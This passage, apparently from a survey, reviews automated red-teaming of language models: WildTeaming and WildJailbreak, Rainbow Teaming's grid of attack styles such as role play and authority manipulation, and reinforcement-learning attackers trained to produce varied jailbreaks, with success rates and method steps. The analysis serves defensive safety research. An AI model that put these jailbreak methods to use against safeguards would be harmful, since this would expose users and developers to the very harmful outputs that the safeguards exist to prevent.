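An attacker that always finds one working prompt but never a second scores $(100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 20\%$. The next table gives the usual success rate and then the distinct-attacks score on 159 HarmBench requests.

| Target | AutoDAN | PAIR | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 89.3%, 19.4% | 94.3%, 59.5% | 93.1%, 88.1% |
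| Mistral 7B | 92.5%, 19.9% | 95.6%, 65.0% | 95.0%, 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | not possible | 88.7%, 61.2% | 92.5%, 65.8% |
| GPT-4 | not possible | 78.6%, 44.9% | 79.9%, 60.1% |

AutoDAN, which rewrites a single handcrafted jailbreak, found a working prompt for nearly every request but hardly ever found a second distinct one, so it scored almost exactly what an attacker with only one idea would score. Its usual success rate is slightly lower than this suggests because that rate counts only one selected prompt per request, while the new score uses all 30.

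The paper reports that WildTeaming found up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as other methods. The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the researchers worked, puts it at 4.5 times, which matches the ratio of WildTeaming's score to AutoDAN's on Vicuna (88.1% to 19.4%). Because AutoDAN scored about 20%, even a perfect score would be only about five times as high. WildTeaming's score was 1.1 to 1.5 times PAIR's.

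The gap between WildTeaming and PAIR may also depend on the similarity cutoff. On Vicuna, the first five successful prompts for a request had an average similarity of 0.79 for PAIR and 0.72 for WildTeaming, on either side of the 0.75 cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, many more of PAIR's prompts might have counted as distinct. When the researchers compared successful prompts across all requests, the averages were almost identical, at 0.530 and 0.527, so WildTeaming's extra variety was among the prompts it found for the same request.

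A set of jailbreak prompts can contain many tactics and still amount to one attack. AutoDAN's successful prompts on Vicuna contained 36 clusters of tactics, more than PAIR's 27 but fewer than WildTeaming's 55. Yet AutoDAN's prompts were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.97. Its handcrafted starting text probably combines many tactics, and most of its rewrites keep them.

Jiang and colleagues also used WildTeaming to build a test set of 2,000 attacks and ran it on 25 models. Some tactics never worked on certain models. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 resisted every attack that asked it to adopt a personality designed for bypassing rules, but 36% of all the attacks succeeded against it. The researchers suspect that developers had trained some models against specific tactics and that this training did not protect them against other tactics.

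### Training on templates and on mined tactics

To see whether broader training data would help, the researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that had not had any safety training. They trained every version on about 300,000 general instruction-following examples, with refusals removed, and varied the safety data they added. They then tested the models on 300 jailbreaks that combined forum templates with HarmBench requests, and on the 2,000 attacks built from mined tactics.

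WildJailbreak contains 262,000 examples of four types. Two types are plain harmful requests and versions of them disguised with two to seven mined tactics, all paired with refusals. The other two are harmless look-alikes of each, paired with helpful answers. For the detective novel example, a disguised look-alike might be a play in which a librarian reveals her favourite recipe. The researchers sampled 50,000 examples of each type for the full training mix.

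The next table shows the results of adding public safety data or WildJailbreak. The two public datasets are HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF.

| Safety data added | Forum attacks that worked | Mined-tactic attacks that worked | Plain harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% | 59.1% |
| Two public datasets | 71.0% | 69.7% | 69.2% |
| Forum templates | 27.3% | 68.3% | 53.5% |
| Two public datasets and forum templates | 27.3% | 67.7% | 66.0% |
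| Full WildJailbreak mix | 14.0% | 1.7% | 3.1% |

Training on forum templates gave the model substantial protection against forum templates but almost none against mined tactics. The model did equally well against forum attacks without the two public datasets. The training and test templates came from the same collection, so the model may have seen some of the test templates during training.

The full WildJailbreak mix worked much better on both tests and hardly affected the model's general abilities. Jiang and colleagues credit the dataset's "diversity and comprehensive coverage". But the dataset also differs from the public data in other ways, including its size, the quality of its refusals and its use of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

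Dataset size alone is unlikely to explain the result. In a separate series with half as much general data, adding only 2,000 WildJailbreak examples cut the success rate of mined-tactic attacks from 72.5% to 9.5%, and of forum attacks from 74.7% to 33.7%. The quality of the refusals may matter more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the public datasets do poorly because their preferred answers are only better than the alternatives, and not necessarily good examples to copy.

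### Harmless look-alikes

The experiments with parts of WildJailbreak complicate the case for variety:

| Part of WildJailbreak added | Forum attacks that worked | Mined-tactic attacks that worked | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 49.3% | 58.2% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful requests and look-alikes | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
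| Disguised harmful requests | 44.3% | 1.0% | 32.1% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful requests and look-alikes | 16.0% | 2.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| All harmful requests | 36.7% | 0.2% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 14.0% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Training on 50,000 varied, disguised harmful requests did not protect the model well against forum templates, and 44.3% of the forum attacks still worked. That rate is about the same as after training on plain requests and their look-alikes, with no disguises, and worse than after training on the forum templates themselves.

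The model trained only on disguised harmful requests seems to have learned to recognize the disguises. It refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written in the same style but answered 32.1% of undisguised harmful requests. Xue and colleagues' model similarly refused harmless rewrites that resembled its training requests. WildJailbreak's hundreds of tactics did not prevent this, perhaps because GPT-4 and Mixtral wrote all the disguised prompts. Even after the researchers removed many prompts with common openings, "you are a" appeared more than 15,000 times in the 82,728 disguised harmful requests.

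Adding harmless prompts disguised like attacks kept the model from using style alone to decide whether to refuse, because the same style now appeared with both refusals and helpful answers. The model had to rely more on the request itself. Forum attacks then succeeded 16.0% of the time, and the model refused 2.8% of the harmless look-alikes. It still answered a fifth of plain harmful requests, so the plain examples in the full mix were useful too.

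Adding the look-alikes also doubled the number of disguised prompts in the training data, which could have helped by itself, but the results with less general data make this unlikely. In that series, forum attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time after training on 5,000 disguised harmful requests and 5,000 look-alikes, compared with 44.3% after training on 50,000 disguised harmful requests without look-alikes.

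### Tests that resemble the training data

The 1.7% figure for mined-tactic attacks probably overstates the protection, because Jiang and colleagues made the test prompts in much the same way as the training prompts. For both sets, a language model wrote the disguises using the 500 most common clusters of tactics. The underlying harmful requests were different, so the test measured how well the model handled new requests in familiar kinds of disguise. The paper describes this as a test within the same distribution.

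The researchers also kept a test attack only if it worked on at least one of the weakest models from several families. This made the tests harder but probably raised the success rates for poorly protected models, including the 71.0% for the model without safety data.

The forum attacks are a better test of how far the protection extends, but they were not entirely new to the model either. Chatbot users paste in templates from forums, and one example in the list of 35 hand-defined tactics is an instruction to answer as DAN. So WildJailbreak may contain many of the ideas behind the forum templates, though in different words.

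Differences of a few points in the forum results could easily come from chance. As the researchers increased the amount of WildJailbreak data from 20,000 to 200,000 examples, the success rate of forum attacks went from 22.3% to 21.7%, 19.7%, 25.0%, 14.0% and 14.0%. The drop from 44.3% to 16.0% is much larger than these swings.

The comparison is fairer when each dataset is tested against the other's attacks. Training on forum templates lowered the success of mined-tactic attacks by less than three points, from 71.0% to 68.3%. Training on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak lowered the success of forum attacks by about 22 points, or about 50 when look-alikes were included. This fits the criticism that training on templates protects a model only against similar templates. However, training on plain requests also lowered the success of forum attacks by 17 to 22 points, so the 22-point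 drop from disguised requests may not come from the variety of tactics.

Two experiments that were not among the reported training runs would have distinguished between the explanations. One would train a model on forum templates containing both harmful and harmless requests, to test whether adding the harmless look-alikes makes training on even a narrow set of disguises useful against others. The other would limit WildJailbreak to a handful of tactics while keeping the number of examples the same.

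Dabas and colleagues later trained models on varied combinations of skills from earlier attacks. They found that the models became much more robust to unseen attacks and still rarely refused harmless requests. They conclude that covering more skills matters, and that more data alone is not enough. They also found that combinations of a few earlier skills explained unseen attacks better as their list of skills grew. Some of that improvement is expected, because a longer list offers more ways to describe any new attack.

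## Rainbow Teaming and the grid of attack styles

WildTeaming gets its variety from thousands of tactics collected beforehand. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only ten attack styles but searches for a working prompt for each. It is a form of quality-diversity search, a family of methods first developed for problems such as robot design.

### The best solution of each kind

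An ordinary search keeps whatever scores highest, so it tends to settle on one or a few good solutions. Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. Rainbow Teaming builds on one such algorithm, MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with the example of a robot. Someone who wants a fast robot first picks other features, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. The algorithm then looks for the fastest robot in each cell of the resulting grid, for example the fastest that is tall and heavy or the fastest that is tall and light.

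If $f(x)$ is the quality of a solution $x$, and $d(x)$ is the cell it belongs to, the goal for each cell $z$ is

$$x_z = \arg\max_{x:\, d(x)=z} f(x).$$

MAP-Elites starts by placing random solutions in the cells that match their features. It then picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of its solution, and measures the copy's quality and features. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. Because solutions compete only within a cell, a fast, short robot can't replace a slow, tall one.

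Searching for all the solutions at once can also improve each of them, because an altered copy of a short robot may be the best tall one so far. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches did. They warn that some cells may stay empty, either because no solution has that combination of features or because the search fails to find one.

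### One round of the search

In Rainbow Teaming, the solutions are prompts. The main experiments use a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, and ten attack styles: slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. Each round has six steps:

1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from the grid, and a different cell to aim for.
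2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its style.
3. A filter discards the result if its BLEU score against the parent is too high. The limit is 0.6.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell and picks the more harmful one. It votes several times, with the answers in both orders.
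6. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the old one.

The four stand-in prompts about the detective novel and the crossword left one cell empty, for someone claiming to be the crossword's editor. Suppose the program picks the play prompt as the parent and targets that cell. The mutator first changes the goal, so the play is now about a librarian who solves the crossword. It then changes the style, and the result might be "As the crossword's editor, I need to check the answer." The new prompt shares almost no wording with the parent, so it passes the filter and can go straight into the empty cell.

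The program more often picks cells whose current prompts are weak, meaning that LlamaGuard gives a low probability $F$ that the answer is unsafe. The temperature $t$, set to 0.1, controls the strength of this bias. If the weights have the form $e^{-F/t}$, a cell with $F = 0.2$ is about 1,100 times as likely to be picked as one with $F = 0.9$.

Samvelyan and colleagues tried using LlamaGuard's score to decide which prompt stays in a cell, but decided against it. The prompts did better according to LlamaGuard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests the search was exploiting LlamaGuard's mistakes. The grid also nearly stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum, whereas a judge that compares two answers can always prefer a more harmful one.

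### Results from 2024

The researchers ran the search for 2,000 rounds, three times per target, with Llama 2 70B as both mutator and judge. They measured success as the share of the 100 prompts in the final grid that got an unsafe answer, with GPT-4 deciding which answers were unsafe. The success rate was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four were small models for the time. A system prompt that stressed safety cut the rate on Llama 2 from 92% to 51%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

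"Rainbow Teaming" compares its method with PAIR on JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful behaviours. Rainbow Teaming generated 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over the list, and PAIR generated 2,000 with the same mutator. The target answered each prompt four times, and one harmful answer was enough for a success.

| Measure | PAIR, same mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks found, according to LlamaGuard | 14 | 66 |
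| Behaviours covered, according to LlamaGuard | 11 | 41 |
| Jailbreaks found, according to JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours covered, according to JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming found more jailbreaks than PAIR with half as many prompts, and its wording was more varied. But one classifier counted eight times as many Rainbow Teaming jailbreaks as the other. An earlier version of PAIR, which used a different attacker model, covered four behaviours according to JailbreakBench's classifier, so Rainbow Teaming's lead may partly reflect a mutator poorly suited to PAIR. If the researchers scored all of PAIR's prompts together, the larger number could also have raised its self-BLEU score, making its wording look less varied.

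Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with two variants, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both were less successful than the full method. In a separate experiment, they searched for trivia questions that Llama 2 would get wrong, using a grid of topics, question words and lengths. The full method filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when writing from scratch, and its questions were less repetitive, with a self-BLEU of 0.50 compared with 0.60. Reusing old questions probably helps here because each rewrite has to change the question to fit a different cell, a requirement the mutator might miss when writing from scratch.

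A finished grid mainly describes one target model. Prompts found on Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, but prompts found on Mistral 7B succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2. A developer therefore can't learn much about a well-defended model from a search on a weaker one.

### Removing the similarity filter

The filter discarded about 24% of the mutator's prompts. When the researchers removed it, the search became more successful and much more repetitive:

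| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The styles overlap, so the search can put nearly the same prompt in many cells. For example, a prompt in which a gangster explains something in slang would fit both "role play" and "slang". Without the filter, the search reused its best prompts this way. Counting filled cells would not have revealed the problem, because the search would still have filled the whole grid.

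*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) argues that the best solutions from different MAP-Elites cells usually have a lot in common, so they tend to lie in a small part of the search space. An engineer can use this similarity to search faster, but a red team that wants different attacks has to counteract it.

This is fairly direct evidence that optimisation makes attacks narrower, a claim Samvelyan and colleagues had supported only with work on other kinds of prompts. Both versions used the same attacker, target and grid, and the search became more repetitive when nothing prevented it. Preventing most of this repetition lowered the success rate by seven percentage points.

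However, this comparison measures only wording and surface similarity, so the unfiltered grid may have lost whole strategies or just expressed the same ones in more similar words. The filter also compares each prompt only with its parent, so it could let through a near-copy of a prompt elsewhere in the grid.

### Training on the prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the method to produce training data. They ran it 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 1,500 prompts, and set aside the 300 from three runs for testing. They had a larger Llama 2 model write refusals to the other 1,200, then fine-tuned the 7B model on those prompts and refusals.

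| Test of Llama 2-chat 7B | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the runs set aside | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

The model looked almost completely fixed on the old prompts, which succeeded about once in 300 attempts. But those prompts came from searches against the model before training, using the same grid and mutator as the training prompts. The new search could adapt to the model's changes by trying other prompts after a refusal until it found one that the training had missed.

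The new search used the same ten styles and ten risk categories. The training data contained 12 prompts for every cell, yet the search still found a working jailbreak for 39% of the cells. A model can therefore learn to refuse a dozen prompts from a cell while remaining vulnerable to others of the same kind. A developer who retested the model only with old prompts would have missed these remaining vulnerabilities. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that repeating the search and training would make the model more robust, but they report only one round.

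The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from diversity, because the researchers did not train another model on the same number of narrow prompts. They could have produced these by running the search without the similarity filter, as 12 such grids would have contained 1,200 prompts with a higher success rate and much less variety. If training on those had also reduced the success rate of a new search to about 39%, the extra variety would have made no difference to that result.

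The PAIR result is weak evidence that the protection extended to another method's attacks. The 14% appears to come from the 14 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison, so there were few successful attacks to begin with. PAIR's instructions also rely partly on role play and endorsement by an authority, and the grid has columns for role play and authority manipulation.

All the training prompts were harmful, so the model may also have learned to refuse the styles themselves. Its scores for mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness hardly changed, but none of those tests used harmless requests written in the ten styles. Jiang and colleagues found the damage on requests of that kind when they trained a model only on disguised harmful requests.

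Samvelyan (2024) reports in the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Rainbow Teaming helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

### Ten styles chosen in advance

Samvelyan and colleagues criticised other attackers for using a single predefined strategy, but their own attacker uses ten predefined ones, and they wrote the examples that show the mutator how to apply each. The ten include no ciphers, requests disguised as programming tasks or conversations over several turns, although such attacks have succeeded on models that resisted other kinds. The search might produce something similar by accident, but nothing in the grid would reward it for doing so.

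"Rainbow Teaming" acknowledges that its features and categories are fixed in advance and that the size of the grid limits the number of prompts. It suggests that future versions could discover the features and categories automatically.

Adding a style to the list is fairly easy, since it creates only ten new cells, but adding another feature multiplies the size of the whole grid. With ten categories for each feature, a third feature would bring the grid to 1,000 cells and a fourth to 10,000. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, identify this exponential growth as the main drawback of MAP-Elites.

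It is also unclear whether the prompts really use the ten styles. MAP-Elites measures the features of each new solution before choosing its cell, but Rainbow Teaming files a prompt under the style that the mutator was told to use, partly because a classifier could make mistakes. Only the risk categories were checked afterwards. LlamaGuard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the assigned category, and 95% of the prompts found on Llama 2 passed.

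Wang and colleagues later ran Rainbow Teaming on their grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles, and used judge models to place each prompt in the grid. The 11 styles are the original ten plus "straightforward request", which uses no disguise. The next table shows the share of cells that several methods filled. Ruby Teaming is a variant of Rainbow Teaming that keeps a memory of earlier successes.

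| Source of prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark requests rewritten by PAIR | 37% | 32% | 35% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| One attacker trained with GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues' four attackers | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Under these rules, Rainbow Teaming left between a third and three-fifths of the grid empty, and on Llama it covered barely more than PAIR's prompts did. Some of the prompts the mutator wrote for a style were probably not recognisable as that style. The judges may also have confused similar styles, but they labelled every method's prompts, so this problem would not be specific to Rainbow Teaming.

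The comparison still favours Wang and colleagues' attackers, which learned from requests that PAIR had rewritten and were rewarded for filling the grid. Rainbow Teaming started from the original requests, which covered only 11% to 13% of the grid. The attackers' success suggests that a fixed grid is quite easy to fill when the attacker trains on it, but it does not address the objection that someone has to choose the styles.

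### More prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts, and keeps every prompt with a harmfulness score above 0.6. On Ministral 8B, it collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report that diversity stayed about the same, at 0.84 for both methods on a scale where 1 means no shared words.

However, they calculated that figure using only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell, because self-BLEU takes too long to compute for large sets. The figure therefore covers only about a hundred of their prompts, which were as varied as Rainbow Teaming's hundred. The other 10,000 or so could include many near-copies, since their filter compares wording and lets through anything with a BLEU score below 0.6.

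Dang and colleagues also reported much higher success rates than Rainbow Teaming's, but their version of Rainbow Teaming seems to have been weak. It succeeded 36% to 47% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, while the original had reached 92% on Llama 3 8B. They ran it for half as many rounds and used a mutator with three billion parameters instead of 70 billion. They also replaced the comparisons between answers with scores from a small version of LlamaGuard, then measured success with a larger version. Samvelyan and colleagues had found that a search guided by LlamaGuard's scores scored higher with LlamaGuard as the judge than with GPT-4, so a judge from another model family would have made the results more convincing.

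The method did less well on GPT-4.1 Nano, a newer commercial model, where it succeeded on 6.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Dang and colleagues list the manual choice of categories as one of their method's limitations, because the grid cannot adapt to attack styles outside its taxonomy.

### New strategies and new features

Another approach lets the list of strategies grow. Li and colleagues had a language model add strategies during their search for attacks on models that take images. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system with a toolbox that can add new attack methods, from simple rewrites to complex optimisation algorithms, and a memory of which combinations worked. The paper compares earlier systems and classes Rainbow Teaming as unable to add new attacks. Unlike a fixed grid, the toolbox can add newly published attacks, but someone else usually has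 to invent them first.

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) changed the grid's features instead. The new grid has six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of prompt length, which makes 216 cells. Encoding is a useful addition because the original grid had nothing like it and it can interact with strategy. On GPT-4o-mini, the strongest attacks combined an encoding with a hypothetical scenario or an imitation of a longer conversation, while encoding alone got only ambiguous answers. A list that treated encoding as another style would probably have missed these combinations.

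The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells. It seems to have run out of cells it could fill, since it added no new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. The program builds its prompts from templates around a single placeholder request, so a given strategy and encoding may allow only a narrow range of lengths. Many of the empty cells could therefore be impossible to fill, as Mouret and Clune warned.

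Mitra's evidence about which attacks work is weaker. The placeholder did not ask for anything specific, and a program judged the answers mainly by looking for refusal phrases. A check of 50 answers suggested that the program was wrong about 12% of the time. The search was small, with 30 prompts in each generation. Mitra took the six strategies from earlier descriptions of jailbreaks, so the new grid is still a list of known ideas, although it can reveal combinations that nobody had tried.

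### Species instead of cells

Shelar and Desell (2026) removed the grid in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, a study from November. Their program groups similar prompts into "species" during the search and picks parents from different species, so that one successful species does not take over. The researchers don't have to name the kinds of attack in advance, but they do have to decide when two prompts are similar.

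They compared two measures of similarity between prompts, the distance between their embeddings and a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They also compared two ways of grouping prompts into species. In the first, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' best member. In the second, it can join by being close to any well-connected member, so a chain of small steps can link two prompts that have little in common.

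These choices greatly affected the results. On a set of 3,139 prompts, embeddings with chaining gave 167 species, with 1.7% of members off topic. The implication model with chaining gave ten species, with 80.6% of members off topic, and one species held 96% of all the grouped prompts.

Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts per run. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with OpenAI's moderation model and reduced the score for refusals. The table gives median results.

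| How the program formed species | Species at the end | Average score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, closeness to the best member | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chaining | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, closeness to the best member | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, chaining | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | none | 0.60 |

The 50 best prompts became less varied in meaning as the search went on, under every method the program used. More species did not reliably slow this down. The version that ended with two species tied for the highest score, but ten runs were too few to show which grouping method worked better.

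The species affected which topics survived. With embeddings and chaining, 21 species across the runs had a best prompt that scored above 0.9, and these species covered 20 different topics. With the implication model and chaining, 70 prompts outside any species scored above 0.9, but 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting success, group structure, diversity of meaning and topic coverage together, because none of these can substitute for the others.

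Their experiment did not measure coverage of strategies. Embeddings depend strongly on a prompt's goal, and the researchers checked their species against the topics of the 50 starting prompts. A species could therefore contain several strategies for the same goal, and one strategy could appear in dozens of species. The original grid covered only ten styles, but it at least required the search to look for attacks in each one.

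## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning at OpenAI

Rainbow Teaming never changes the language model that writes its prompts, but another approach trains this attacker model by reinforcement learning. After each round of attacks, the training program adjusts the attacker's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the prompts that the judge scored highly.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce repetitive prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Reinforcement learning worked better than their other methods, but with a setting that favoured success, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". A typical question was "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

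In December 2024, a team at OpenAI described an attacker designed to avoid this repetition.

### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker has only three prompts for the detective novel. Before training, it sends the play prompt 30% of the time, the editor prompt 10% and a direct question 60%. The judge's average scores are 0.8 for the play prompt, 1.0 for the editor prompt and 0 for the direct question. As in the VERA example, an attacker trained only to maximise the average score would do best by always sending the editor prompt. Korbak and Perez (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this kind of collapse is unavoidable when reward is the only objective.

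Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the attacker before training. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability of writing prompt $x$, $\pi(x)$ is the trained attacker's and $R(x)$ is the reward, training maximises

$$\sum_x \pi(x) R(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best attacker. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero:

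$$R(x) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. VERA's objective, including its entropy term, is the special case in which $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the judge's score.

The next table applies the formula to the three prompts.

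| Penalty | Play | Editor | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 29% | 71% | 0.02% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.01% | 99.99% | almost 0% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the best attacker still uses both working prompts. With $\beta = 0.02$, it uses the editor prompt almost exclusively, even though the play prompt scores 0.8. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. An attacker with a weak penalty will therefore abandon a good strategy for a slightly better one, or for one that the judge overrates. A strong penalty preserves more variety, but also prompts that don't work. With $\beta = 1$, the attacker would still ask the direct question in 39% of its attempts.

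### Collapse when rewards are equal

If the play and editor prompts earned the same reward, the exponential terms would cancel, and the best attacker would use the prompts in the base model's ratio of three to one, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a problem too, because a strategy that was rare before training stays rare relative to the others. The fixed ratio also means that if such an attacker sends only play prompts, the cause must be the training process, since using both prompts maximizes the objective.

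One likely cause is limited sampling, because an attacker learns only from the prompts it writes. If it makes 16 attempts at each goal and uses a certain strategy 1% of the time, that strategy has only about a 15% chance of appearing in those attempts. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studied this effect in training without a KL penalty. When several outputs earn the same reward, one may appear more often in a batch by luck. It then gets a larger total update and is more likely to appear in the next batch. In a small simulation where the outputs started with equal probabilities, training still collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

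Luck isn't even necessary if one output starts ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised model with no sampling noise. If $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Each output's advantage counts in proportion to its current probability, so the more common of two equally good outputs pulls further ahead.

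Suppose the play and editor prompts both earn a reward of 1 and the direct question earns 0, with the same starting probabilities as before and no KL penalty. When the direct question has fallen from 60% to 10%, the play prompt has risen from 30% to 80% and the editor prompt is back at 10%. When the direct question reaches 1%, the play prompt is at 95% and the editor prompt is at 4%. This calculation assumes each prompt's probability can be adjusted separately, but a real language model's outputs share parameters, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

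Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that an attacker rewarded only for success came to produce less diverse attacks even when the target stayed fixed.

### A reward for curiosity

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to solve the problem by also rewarding the attacker for novelty. For a prompt $x$ that gets answer $y$, their objective is

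$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

The $\lambda_E$ term is an entropy bonus, like the one in VERA's objective. The $B_i$ are two novelty rewards, one for low self-BLEU against earlier prompts and the other for low embedding similarity to them.

Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty rewards depend on which prompts the attacker has already tried. An attacker that picks at random from the same ten prompts keeps getting the same entropy bonus, but its novelty rewards fall as the prompts repeat.

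Hong and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters as the attacker. In one test, it added a few words to film reviews to make another copy of GPT-2 continue them with toxic text. The curious attacker succeeded about as often as one trained with only the success reward and the KL penalty, and its prompts varied more in wording and meaning. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often, perhaps because exploring helped it find prompts that worked.

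Simpler remedies were less effective. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but lowered success, which is consistent with the formula for the best attacker. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly made the prompts more varied, but still less varied than the curious attacker's. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the distance between embeddings but did not improve self-BLEU.

The team also found 196 prompts to which Llama 2 7B, a model with extensive safety training, gave answers that a classifier labeled toxic. The classifier was probably wrong about some of them. In one published example, the attacker asked about the most important thing a child can do for a parent. Llama replied that the question made no sense because a child cannot do anything for a parent. The classifier gave this answer an 85% probability of being toxic, but the answer seems merely incorrect.

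Zhao and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit the curiosity reward by repeating an unusual prompt. They also object to maximising the harmfulness score. They see little reason to prefer an attack that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, especially since the classifier is imperfect. But with $\beta = 0.1$, that gap would make the higher-scoring attack 3.7 times as likely, relative to its base probability. They instead set a threshold for the average score. Their program gives the score more weight when the average is below the threshold and less when it is above, which leaves the attacker freer to pursue variety.

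### OpenAI's attacker

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits red teaming into two parts. A language model first produces a wide range of goals, and the attacker then learns to achieve them. The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, because a safety-trained model might have refused to write attacks. The target was GPT-4 Turbo.

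Each goal has its own grading rule. For example, if the goal is to make the target say that the user has won a car, the rule checks whether the answer mentions winning a car. The researchers got some goals by showing a language model a few examples and asking for 200 more. For jailbreaks, they had a model extract goals and rules from an Anthropic dataset of prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used 5,000 of these for training and 654 for testing.

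During training, a judge model receives the rule as a yes-or-no question about the target's answer, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the score. Because each goal has its own rule, an attacker shouldn't be able to get the maximum score on every goal by reusing one successful prompt.

The attacker also receives an example attack for each goal and gets a higher reward if the embedding of its first attempt is close to the example's. The examples rarely work, but they differ from one another, so resembling them keeps the attacks for different goals varied.

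The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal, five in training. After each one, the program reports whether it succeeded and asks for a different prompt. From the second attempt onwards, the reward depends on how much the new prompt differs from the most similar earlier one:

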